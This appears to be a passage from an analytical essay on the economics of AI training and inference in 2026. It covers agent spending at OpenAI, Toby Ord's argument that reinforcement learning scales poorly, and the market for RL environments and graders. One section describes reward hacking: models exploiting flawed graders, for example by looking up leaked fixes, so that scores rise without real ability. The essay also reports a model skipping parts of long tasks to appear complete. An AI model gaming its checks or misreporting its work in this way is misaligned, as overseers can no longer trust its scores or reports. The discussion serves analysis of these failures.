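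Some difficult work is now cheap. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations from research in theoretical physics. The model reached the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The calculations were well defined and had answers the researchers could check, so the model did not have to find a worthwhile question or choose among several vague aims. Even so, the result shows that cost is not a reliable guide to a task's difficulty, since an average item on the Intelligence Index cost twice as much at Astra's highest setting.

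### Spending on record mathematical results

The mathematical proofs of 2026 may well be the most expensive single answers yet, but the developers have released almost nothing about their cost. When OpenAI launched Astra, it announced two results about gaps between prime numbers. One showed that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240. OpenAI published the proofs with abridged chains of thought and material for verification, but readers can't tell from these how many tokens the model wrote or how many other attempts failed.

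The public record shows when the searches behind October's larger results succeeded, but no figures are known for their compute, cost, duration or number of agents. On October 18, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a version that proof-checking software could verify followed the next day. Anthropic dates the core of its new algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, to October 16, and says that an internal Claude model found it without human input.

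At Latent Space's rate of $6 an hour, 100 agents working for a week would generate about $100,000 worth of tokens. That is a plausible budget for a famous open problem, but no evidence links it to what either company did. The proofs show that current models can produce such results at a price the developers were willing to pay, but not whether that price was closer to that of the $3 physics calculations or that of a training run.

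### Agent use by OpenAI's researchers

The best evidence on sustained heavy use comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It reports that by mid-August the median member of the company's research organisation, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of inference a day, and the member at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Before June, the organisation's agents had worked fewer total hours than its people. By mid-August, they were completing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

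In October Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the recent doubling time of this use at roughly a month. The estimate comes from fits that allow the growth rate to change at a breakpoint, so it describes only the latest stretch of the year. Growth was uneven in OpenAI's chart for the median researcher. As Willison (2026) describes it, daily use was near zero in February, about $50 in April and $150 in June, then levelled off until late July before climbing to roughly $600 by late August. Growth from $50 to $600 in four to five months is about three and a half doublings, or one every five or six weeks. The final climb was faster, with about two doublings in little more than a month.

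Willison's best guess is that this jump began when employees gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the jump could come from Astra's higher price. OpenAI values the tokens at what outside customers would pay, and at September prices a token from Astra cost two and a half times as much as one from GPT-5.6 Sol. An employee who switched models and used the same number of tokens would have appeared to spend that much more. This could account for a large part of a fourfold rise, though Astra also tends to use fewer tokens for the same work. The dollar figures also don't measure OpenAI's own costs, since the company does not pay retail prices.

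The hours worked by agents also rose, and this measure does not depend on token prices. OpenAI found that more of its researchers were running four or more agents at once. In January they mainly used agents to write research and infrastructure code. By August they were also using them heavily for technical help and for monitoring experiments. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

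Total spending is the number of tasks multiplied by their average cost, so it can rise even as each task gets cheaper. If the cost of a task falls to a fifth and people run thirty times as many, spending grows sixfold. People also give longer tasks to a model that can finish a day's work, and each of these uses far more tokens than the short questions they asked before. Such work now accounts for almost all output tokens within OpenAI. The company's *How agents are transforming work* attributes 99.8% of the weekly total to Codex, its agent for coding and office tasks.

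The jump at OpenAI probably had more to do with agents becoming useful for more kinds of work than with falling prices, since it seems to have come with a model that cost more per token. Cost still rules out many uses outside the laboratories, where users pay full price. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to justify for many tasks.

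Spending cannot keep doubling every month for long. Twelve more doublings would raise the median researcher's spending from $600 a day to about $2.5 million a day, while Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

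## The view that reinforcement learning returns too little

Developers have increased both RL and inference compute, but the same proportional increase may improve a model far more when applied to inference. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, estimated that an improvement that takes 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more RL compute. In his view, early reasoning models improved with little additional compute only because their RL started from almost nothing, and developers could afford perhaps one more tenfold increase in RL compute. After that, most gains would have to come from longer and more expensive answers.

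### The accuracy curves for o1 and o3

The estimate starts from two charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the announcement of o1. One plots the model's accuracy on AIME problems against the compute used for RL, and the other plots it against the compute used for each answer. Both compute axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of about 100. The points on both charts lie close to a straight line.

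Across that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that the RL line was half as steep. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% with RL therefore takes twice the distance on the logarithmic compute axis. Doubling the distance squares the multiple, so RL requires a 10,000-fold (100²) increase in compute, compared with 100-fold for inference.

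Small errors in reading the charts change Ord's figure of 10,000 a lot. A rise of 33 points over a 100-fold increase in compute is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, so a 60-point climb would take 3.6 tenfold increases, or a factor of about 4,300. The launch chart for o3 covers a longer range, on another version of the AIME. It shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in training compute, three for o1 and one more for o3. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, or a factor of about 7,400 for a 60-point climb. Ord's 10,000 is a round number, but the factor is in the thousands on both readings.

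Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), objects that the o1 charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axes. Ord's revised paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), resolves the second problem by reproducing a version with labelled axes, which do span a factor of 100. The small number of points remains a weakness. The RL curve may also overstate RL's returns. OpenAI (2025) wrote that with o3 it had raised both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another factor of ten. If the model wrote longer answers as training went on, the curve includes some of the benefit of extra inference, and RL alone returned even less than Ord estimated.

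The AIME's maximum score does not explain the shallower RL line, although it could distort the comparison because improvements near 100% add few points. OpenAI reported 98.4% for o3 on the 2025 AIME when the model could run Python code, and warned against comparing such results with scores obtained without tools. One way to correct for the ceiling is to measure progress in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no maximum. The climb from 20% to 80% is 2.77 on that scale and RL's climb from 33% to 66% is 1.37, so RL still gained only about half as much from the same multiple of compute.

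A bigger problem is that the curves don't cover tasks the weaker model could not do with any amount of inference compute. One reader raised this in the comments on *How Well Does RL Scale?*, arguing that extra inference eventually stops helping and that RL raises the level at which that happens. The reader asked whether xAI could match the finished Grok 4 by giving the pre-RL version 100 times more inference compute.

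Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful and considered this its main benefit. In his comparison of two Claude models, the one with RL could make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long, and most of the improvement came from the extra length. Most of RL's benefit therefore comes with a higher cost per request. Epoch AI accepts this part of the argument but adds that RL also lets models solve some tasks that no amount of inference could have solved before, largely because they can keep working productively for longer. A ratio calculated from one mathematics test does not measure the value of those tasks.

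OpenAI has published RL curves only for the AIME, so Ord looked for indirect evidence elsewhere. If a 10,000-fold increase in RL is worth a hundredfold increase in inference, a tenfold increase in RL should be worth about a threefold increase (√10) in inference. OpenAI's comparison of o1 and o3 fits this rule, since o3 needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on tests of coding and graduate-level science. Ord's rule would imply that GPT-5 used ten times as much RL as o3, but OpenAI has not disclosed the amount, so this comparison cannot test the rule. Other changes between these models may account for part of the savings in tokens.

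There are no curves for other companies. Ord infers that none of them can be getting much better returns from RL than OpenAI, since their models are about as good as OpenAI's. This is weak evidence, because a company with better returns could have reached the same level with less compute.

The curves also come from older methods. Epoch AI points to a controlled experiment in which a newer training recipe gained more than twice as much accuracy per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, although at a far smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL while it was a tiny share of the training bill. If better methods doubled the slope of the o1 RL curve, it would be as steep as the inference curve, and the factor of 10,000 would fall to 100.

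### From the curves to a millionfold increase

Ord then asks how much RL it would take to equal one of the jumps from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, each of which used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. He relies on two earlier estimates of how training trades off against inference, one by Andy Jones from board games in 2021 and one by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI in 2023. Both found that 100 times more training was worth about 1,000 times more inference. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference,

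100 × pretraining ≈ 1,000 × inference ≈ 1,000² × RL = 1,000,000 × RL

xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips. Starting from that run, Ord calculates, a millionfold increase would require a million data centres of the same size and five years of the world's electricity production.

This is the least reliable step in the argument, because both estimates of the exchange rate predate reasoning models and squaring the rate magnifies any error. If 100 times more pretraining were equivalent to only 300 times more inference, the answer would be 90,000 instead of a million.

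Ord's figures imply that RL needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain. Jacob, a commenter on *How Well Does RL Scale?*, guessed that the true multiple was between one and a half and two. A GPT-sized jump would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute. For a run that already used 10²⁶ FLOP on RL, even a 1,000-fold increase would mean 10²⁹ FLOP, or about $200 billion at the rate DeepSeek paid to train V3.

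Vladimir Nesov questioned in the same comments whether RL has to compete with pretraining. A developer can scale both, and slow returns from RL do not reduce the returns from pretraining. RL can also teach skills that a model cannot learn from ordinary text. Nesov gave the example of a developer with 10²⁸ FLOP to spend. Even if RL's best share were 5% based only on skills that either method can teach, the developer might give it 70% to gain the skills that only RL can teach. In his view, poor returns from RL would slow overall progress once pretraining ran out of natural text, at around 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

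Ord replied that his own figures also support a mixture, with twice as many tenfold increases in inference as in RL, for example 10,000 times more inference with 100 times more RL. RL would then provide about a fifth of the combined gain, because it would have half as many tenfold increases, each with half the effect. He worried that if pretraining slows, developers will have no way to get large general improvements for a one-off training cost. Nesov answered that general improvements might not be essential if RL could teach a model enough separate skills for it to start preparing its own training for new jobs.

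### What a model can learn from a pass-fail grade

Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published shortly before on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests one reason for poor returns. In pretraining, the model predicts each token and then sees the right answer. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, so the model can learn at most that much from each token. Because much of any text is predictable, Ord puts the realistic figure at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

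With a pass-fail grade, the model learns only whether a whole rollout succeeded, which is at most one bit. For a rollout of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or one thirty-thousandth of the figure for pretraining. The compute per token is similar (8 FLOP per parameter for RL and 6 for pretraining), so the gap per FLOP is about as wide. A long agent task can take a million tokens, which widens the gap to a factor of about three million.

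A rollout yields a full bit only when the model has an even chance of success. At a pass rate of p, the expected information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a 1% pass rate, the expected yield is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits per rollout. A success conveys 6.64 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure conveys only 0.0145 bits. The model would need about 12 rollouts, or more than 120,000 tokens, to gain one bit. Choosing tasks of moderate difficulty avoids most of this loss. Microsoft AI, for example, keeps only groups with pass rates between 10% and 80%, which holds the expected yield above 0.46 bits per rollout.

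Ord warns that these upper limits may matter much less than they appear to. A grader that gives partial credit can convey more than one bit. Bits also differ in value. The exact wording of a hasty website comment contains plenty of information that no user will ever need, while success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant to doing that task. Another commenter on *How Well Does RL Scale?* noted that o3 can have absorbed very few bits that o1 had not, yet the difference is easy to notice even when both think for the same amount of time.

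Ord guesses that RL's low information yield limits the breadth of what a model learns more than the depth. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that the model's developers never had in mind, while RL mostly improves the skills they chose to train.

Jacob found a further gap in the argument. If RL simply needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining for the same information, its curve would sit further to the right but would be just as steep. A shallower curve requires the yield to fall as training proceeds. Ord conceded that his explanation was not quite the right shape, and then proposed a repair based on the length of rollouts. By his reading of a chart in the R1 paper, R1's responses grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps n, total compute grows as n², so 100 times more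 compute allows only 10 times more steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of n, then

log n = ½ log(compute)

and the curve is half as steep as it would be with rollouts of constant length. This would account for the whole difference between the o1 curves if inference scaled as well as pretraining, which contradicts the exchange rate Ord used for his millionfold figure. He said himself that the repair relied on some large assumptions. Jacob agreed with the calculation and pointed out that it suggests a remedy, since trainers can control the length of rollouts.

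### Why the early gains were nearly free

Poor returns hardly mattered while RL was a tiny part of training. If pretraining costs 1 and RL costs r, the total is 1 + r, and ten times more RL multiplies it by (1 + 10r) / (1 + r). The result depends almost entirely on where the developer starts:

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times |
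| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. OpenAI would have gained as much from 9% more training compute as from tripling the tokens in every answer. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, as xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested it did, the same gain requires 5.5 times as much total training compute. By Ord's estimate, RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while total training cost had at most doubled, but another millionfold increase would multiply that total by about a million.

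He thought that RL compute at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was not quite at parity with pretraining compute but probably close. In October he expected that they could increase RL compute one more tenfold beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended. The revised paper in November widened this to "a further 10x or 100x". A hundredfold increase from parity would raise total training compute about fiftyfold. Starting from a tenth of pretraining compute, it would still raise the total tenfold, so it would be cheap only for a developer starting well below that. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* had already forecast, on similar grounds, that growth in RL compute would slow to about fourfold a year once it caught up.

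### When more RL pays for itself

After parity, a developer can still come out ahead if the model is used enough. Suppose pretraining and RL each cost 100, in any currency. Ten times more RL costs an extra 900. By Ord's rule, the new model then needs about a third as many tokens for the same results, so a deployment bill of D falls to D/3. The extra training pays for itself when

2D/3 > 900, or D > 1,350

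At the threshold, the developer spends 1,350 on deployment without the extra RL, or the same total with it, split into 900 for training and 450 for deployment. The threshold is almost seven times the 200 originally spent on training.

When RL costs 1, a tenfold increase costs an extra 9 and breaks even at a deployment bill of 13.5. For the increase from 1,000 to 10,000, the step after the one that reaches parity, the break-even bill is 13,500. A developer that only just broke even on the previous step would now be spending 450 on deployment, so use would have to grow thirtyfold to justify the next step.

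Other costs raise the threshold. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes utilisation of 5% to 20% for RL and 15% to 35% for pretraining. At the midpoints, each FLOP of RL costs twice as much as a FLOP of pretraining. A developer using equal compute for both would pay 100 for pretraining and 200 for RL, and the threshold would double to 2,700. A bigger final run may also need more experiments beforehand, and Epoch AI found that final runs made up less than half of research compute at all three companies it examined.

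The savings from RL also have to arrive before other improvements lower the same costs. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year because of smaller models, shorter reasoning and better hardware. At the tenfold rate, a result that costs $50,000 today could cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two. Epoch AI argues from this trend that expensive inference is a temporary burden. But the trend also weakens the case for buying more RL just to save tokens, because a developer that waited six to eight months would get a threefold saving anyway. Some of the decline depends on earlier RL, however, since developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones. Epoch AI also cautions that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained this way.

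The calculation leaves out revenue from work that no earlier model could do. One of Ord's commenters expected people to pay much more for models that can finish longer and more valuable tasks. Ord replied that many consumers pay around $1 a day and doubted that most would go much beyond $10, so answers that cost 100 times more would have few buyers. He allowed, with some scepticism, that fields such as coding might be different. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, which suggests that such fields are different, though OpenAI does not pay retail prices.

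### The forecast and the models of 2026

An RL curve for a model released in 2026 would be the clearest test of Ord's forecast, but no leading developer has published one. Some developers did keep spending on RL after the cheap phase ended. Cursor went past parity with its Composer models, though it had not paid to pretrain the base model for Composer 2.5, so its costs were quite different from those in Ord's calculation. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, was working mostly on RL by February. This is evidence of demand for RL, but it doesn't measure the returns.

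Anthropic's figures fit the forecast better. Most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for all their training, or at most about 170 times Epoch AI's high estimate for R1's RL stage alone. Those models improved without increases close to the size that Ord considered unaffordable.

OpenAI's results are harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens on coding tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the saving Ord's rule predicts from ten times more RL. But OpenAI had also worked on pretraining, and SemiAnalysis reports that the company has fixed its earlier problems there. Less than three months later, GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task. Under Ord's rule, achieving that saving through RL alone would take roughly 44 times as much RL compute (6.7²). Better methods, a smaller model or a lower profit margin are more likely explanations.

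By October 2026 OpenAI's models were proving conjectures that had been open for decades, so anyone who read the essay as predicting an early plateau in reasoning would have been wrong. Ord had allowed for another jump or two, and he told commenters that his narrower main claim was that adding compute would do less to drive progress than before. The original essay ended by suggesting that developers "may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. Ord admitted that the line came across more strongly than he intended, and the revised paper has "may be losing" instead.

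His argument about how much compute RL scaling requires has held up well. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL still raises total training compute 5.5 times, however good the methods are. The factor of 10,000 is much less certain, because it describes OpenAI's early methods on a single kind of test. Epoch AI expects that returns have improved since then, largely because developers now have better and more varied training tasks.

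## The view that good tasks and graders are scarce

If better tasks raise the returns on RL, a shortage of them could hold a developer back even when it has spare chips. Pretraining could use text already on the internet, but RL has no comparable stock of tasks, and SemiAnalysis notes that developers have to build most of them from scratch. In a January 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain published interviews with 18 people at environment startups and AI developers. They argue that a developer adding RL compute without varied, high-quality tasks risks wasting much of it, and call task creation a key bottleneck. Some interviewees sell environments and have an interest in that conclusion, but researchers at companies that use these environments described the same problems.

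### What makes a task useful

A task consists of a grader and a prompt that sets an objective, and the model attempts it in an environment. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the environment is a copy of Excel, the prompt asks for a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. A copy of an application can support hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment often supports only one because each bug needs the repository in a particular state.

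A task's difficulty has to suit the model, since GRPO gets no training signal from a task that the model always fails or always solves. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a 2% pass rate, a group of 64 rollouts has no successes 27% of the time, and a group of 128 has none about 8% of the time. A task with a pass rate of zero may be impossible, which a builder can rule out by having another person solve it without seeing the answer.

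Tasks also become less useful as the model learns to solve them. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Such a task still gives 92% of the maximum signal by Bay and Yearick's formula, so the reason for dropping it is presumably that the model can learn more from harder tasks. A good collection therefore includes some tasks that the model cannot yet solve. As the model improves, those tasks become useful, and the developer needs harder ones to replace them.

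Harder tasks tend to be longer and more elaborate. Math problems are the easiest to produce because many need no environment, but interviewees thought demand for them might be shrinking. Demand was growing for tasks based on office work, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records, and for tasks that involve several applications. In early coding tasks, the model had to make failing tests pass, while newer ones may also include the project-management software and code editor that an engineer would use.

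### Prices, buyers and quality

Barber and Denain's interviews give the fullest public picture of what developers pay. The price of a simple website copy comes from SemiAnalysis.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | up to $20,000, rarely |
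| A supplier's contract | often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the non-exclusive price |

OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, according to SemiAnalysis. At $20,000 each, 300 of them would cost $6 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. SemiAnalysis believes that Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers and is often a new company's first customer, probably because competition among suppliers lowers prices. OpenAI buys from fewer companies but spends more on data overall, and it is building its own team to avoid paying suppliers' margins. More than 35 companies sell environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers.

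The Information reported the largest spending figure in September 2025, when it wrote that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The amount Anthropic went on to spend is not public. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates much lower spending, tens of millions of dollars a year, likely to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $100 million growing fivefold would reach only half of $1 billion. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that Wing VC invested in an environment builder alongside insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so the firm has a stake in this market.

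Newer figures cover training data of all kinds. Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade tasks for AI developers, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% of the revenue, or $560 million, came from developers of large models, and Mercor paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. In July it bought Deeptune, a startup that builds reinforcement-learning environments, and said its annual recurring revenue had reached $2 billion, according to *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026). By November investors valued Mercor at $20 billion, as its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

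These sums are still small next to spending on compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, about four times the amount it discussed spending on environments. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion a quarter by the third quarter of 2026. A billion dollars a year would be about 2.5% of that. Anthropic could afford many more tasks if suppliers could make them well enough.

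Suppliers find it difficult to produce more tasks at the required quality. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find, but that managing them and checking their work is hard. Another said this difficulty was the only thing limiting the company's revenue. Few people are good at supervising contractors, who may hand the work to a language model. A researcher at one developer complained about the many website copies that suppliers hastily build with AI, which are too buggy to use. OpenAI's Sherwin Wu also noted a shortage of startups able to meet the leading developers' changing needs, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025).

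### Why a cheap task can be expensive

A poor task uses as much compute as a good one. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, calculated how much that might be. They work at Mechanize, which sells RL environments and would benefit if developers accepted the argument. Their calculation is

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts = $480 per task per run

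$480 × 5 uses = $2,400 over the task's life

The price is what xAI charged for Grok 4's output, and 64 is the number of rollouts per problem in DeepSeek-R1's training. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast, since Mechanize was seeing about 100,000 tokens per rollout in August 2025 and assumed that transcripts would grow fivefold in a year. At 100,000 tokens, the lifetime cost is $480, which is why the essay put the sensible price of a task at around $500 at the time.

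Erdil and colleagues treat tasks and compute as complements, so each is worth more when the developer has enough of the other. If a developer spends $2,400 on compute per task, a $100 task costs $2,500 in total and a $1,000 task costs $3,400. The more expensive task is the better purchase if the model learns at least 36% more from it. If compute cost only $20 per task, the totals would be $120 and $1,020, and the model would have to learn at least 8.5 times as much from the more expensive task.

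The $2,400 is a rough figure. It uses a retail price, which overstates the cost to a developer that could not have sold the same capacity to customers. But it covers only generating the rollouts, and updating the model on them takes about three times as many FLOP. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a much lower estimate in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He guessed that a long rollout costs $0.10 to $1 and that a hard software task needs 100 to 1,000 of them, for a total of $10 to $1,000. Mechanize's 320 rollouts (64 × 5) fall within his range, so the estimates differ because Mechanize put the cost of each rollout at $7.50. Greenblatt still agreed that it could be reasonable to spend about as much on building an environment as on the compute to train on it.

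Neither estimate shows that models learn more from expensive tasks. DeepSeek trained V3.2 partly on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. At $1,000 each, they would have cost about $25 million, roughly four times the cost of training V3. But V3.2 also had a small compute budget. The minimum DeepSeek gave for post-training was 10% of pretraining. For V3, that share was worth about $540,000, or $22 per coding task if all of it went to those tasks. Mechanize's argument would favour cheap tasks in that case. It applies mainly to developers with far larger RL runs.

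Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year leading developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task and rely less on automatically generated tasks. Five months later, Barber and Denain's interviewees said that tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each. These prices were already far above those of mass-produced tasks, but mostly below the forecast.

### How flawed graders reward cheating

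Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task. In a coding task, for example, a careless builder may leave later versions of the code in the repository, where the model can look up the fix instead of working it out. Training uses only the score, so a rollout that cheated gets the same advantage as one that solved the problem, and both kinds of behaviour become more likely.

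The same flaw does more damage on a hard task. Suppose the model cheats successfully in 1% of its rollouts. If it solves the task honestly 30% of the time, about 3% of the rewarded rollouts involve cheating. If it solves the task honestly only 2% of the time, that share rises to a third. Developers therefore need the most reliable graders for tasks at the edge of the model's ability, which are also the tasks they most want.

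More compute also makes rare exploits easier to find. If a model tries a trick once in 10,000 rollouts, a group of 64 rollouts has a 0.6% chance of including it. If 1,000 tasks share the flaw, the run makes 64,000 attempts and will almost certainly find the trick. Each reward then makes the trick more likely in later rollouts. The average score can keep rising while the model's ability to do the tasks as intended stays the same, so a developer that watches only the score could keep paying for compute that mostly trains the model to cheat.

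Builders can fix a grader once they notice the problem, but one founder said this takes many rounds of checking. Barber and Denain report that reward hacking remained a top concern, although models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

Greenblatt ran into a related problem when he tried to automate research projects in early 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 consistently failed to finish long tasks thoroughly and often skipped large parts of them. Greenblatt suspected that poor incentives in RL explained some of the apparent stupidity he saw in such projects. A grader that rewards work for looking complete could produce this behaviour, but he did not test the cause. Better prompts and supporting software fixed much of it, so these failures were more a burden on users than a hard limit on the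 model's abilities.

### Whether better environments would bring a jump

Some people expect progress to speed up sharply once developers have good tasks, because developers have so far increased RL compute while training on bad ones. Greenblatt mocked this promise in the title of his 2025 essay. Believers can repeat it after every disappointing increase in RL. He expected better environments to account for a substantial part of future progress, but not to push it above the existing trend. Developers had already been improving their environments in late 2024 and 2025, and those improvements had contributed to the trend. Without further improvements, progress would have slowed.

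One reply is that developers had only just begun to take the quality of environments seriously, so most of the benefit was still to come. Greenblatt answered that people who moved to building environments would be leaving other work nearly as valuable. He accepted that environments might be a much better use of their time, but he saw little public evidence for it. He also thought developers could afford to improve environments a great deal, since a billion dollars would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each.

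Another reply is that progress would jump once AI could build good environments for itself. Greenblatt expected a more gradual effect, because models would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build excellent ones alone. He guessed that human engineers take a few days to build a new class of high-quality environments, so a model would need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time to do the same. He thought this was perhaps three years away.

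Progress over the following months was faster than he had expected. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *METR time horizons*, an early 2026 post on LessWrong, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee notes that Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and reliably solved four of them.

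Greenblatt's own trials led him to think, by March 2026, that public models could complete some software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, as long as the results were easy and cheap to check and the work needed few new ideas. He had expected the models' time horizon on such tasks to be four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it was about 20 times as long. He nearly doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, to a little under 30%.

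His forecast was therefore too cautious, but better environments may not have produced the jump he had doubted. Greenblatt's main explanation is that a model can write its own tests and keep improving its work against them until the budget runs out. In a reply to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* on the Alignment Forum, a reader adds that the largest of these projects are easy to divide among many agents. Both explanations concern how people use the finished model. One of Greenblatt's reasons for expecting faster progress in 2026 than in 2025 was a substantial increase in training compute, which he thought would probably go mostly to pretraining.

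Greenblatt observed that some tasks are easy for a developer to grade in training but hard for the model to check while it works. If a shortage of graders in training were the main limit, models should do nearly as well on those tasks as on tasks they can check themselves. His impression was that they do much worse, and that the further drop to tasks nobody can easily grade is smaller. This suggests that a model's ability to check its work during use matters more than the supply of graders for RL. That is one researcher's view, though, and he also found that models' taste and judgment were improving more slowly than their general skills as agents, especially in areas where RL is hard.

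### Environments built by AI

Developers can already automate much of the work of making coding tasks. SemiAnalysis describes a public project, SWE-rebench, which started with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a code project) from 30,000 repositories on GitHub. A program kept those that fixed a described problem and came with tests, and a language model wrote the instructions for installing each project. The pipeline then ran the tests before and after the human programmer's fix, and accepted a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, every failing test passed after it, and no other test broke. It kept 21,336 tasks, or just under 5% of the original pull requests.

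Another project, SWE-smith, gets more tasks from each repository by having a language model add bugs to working code and keeping only the bugs that existing tests detect. SemiAnalysis thinks the leading developers probably combine the two methods. DeepSeek used 24,667 GitHub tasks for V3.2, which shows that a developer can use extracted tasks at scale, but not how much they contributed to the model's performance.

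These methods depend on tests programmers have already written, and most other work has no equivalent. In 2026 Greenblatt was still unsure whether models could build RL environments well, because it is hard to check whether an environment is sound. He also did not know how much harm it would do if a fairly large share were flawed. If the harm is small, developers can generate environments in bulk and accept some bad ones. Otherwise, people will have to keep inspecting them, and quality control will remain the bottleneck.

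### Grading work without checkable answers

Passing tests is only part of good software engineering. A researcher told Barber and Denain that several solutions may pass while one has a much better design. Reports, presentations and legal advice are even harder to grade. OpenAI's GDPval, a test based on work from 44 occupations, has experts compare a model's output with a human professional's. Expert grading of this kind is too expensive for RL. Grading 64 rollouts on each of 10,000 tasks would take 640,000 judgments, which would cost $32 million at $50 each.

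Developers therefore have models grade the work against rubrics, and an expert needs to write each rubric only once. Mercor's contractors write many of these rubrics. SemiAnalysis reports that a few companies are trying to have models write them too, using information from reliable databases. But it also reports that in January 2026 the leading developers still mainly bought human-made data.

The evidence that model graders can replace human judgment is thin. In 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write proofs in ordinary language, and its success was rumoured to come from a new verification method. Greenblatt guessed that the advance was real but would add less than three months of progress to agents' software work. Google DeepMind had done about as well, probably without the same method. Greenblatt later saw models'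 judgment improve slowly, which is a further reason for doubt, since a grader made from a similar model may miss the same faults.

Developers can also do without a reliable grader by fine-tuning a model on a few good examples of finished work. One interviewee said this method was becoming more common for tasks that mix reasoning with tool use. A founder said developers trailing the leaders often preferred it because large RL systems are hard to build. The method needs only one good attempt per task, but someone still has to recognise it as good.

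### Training on real use

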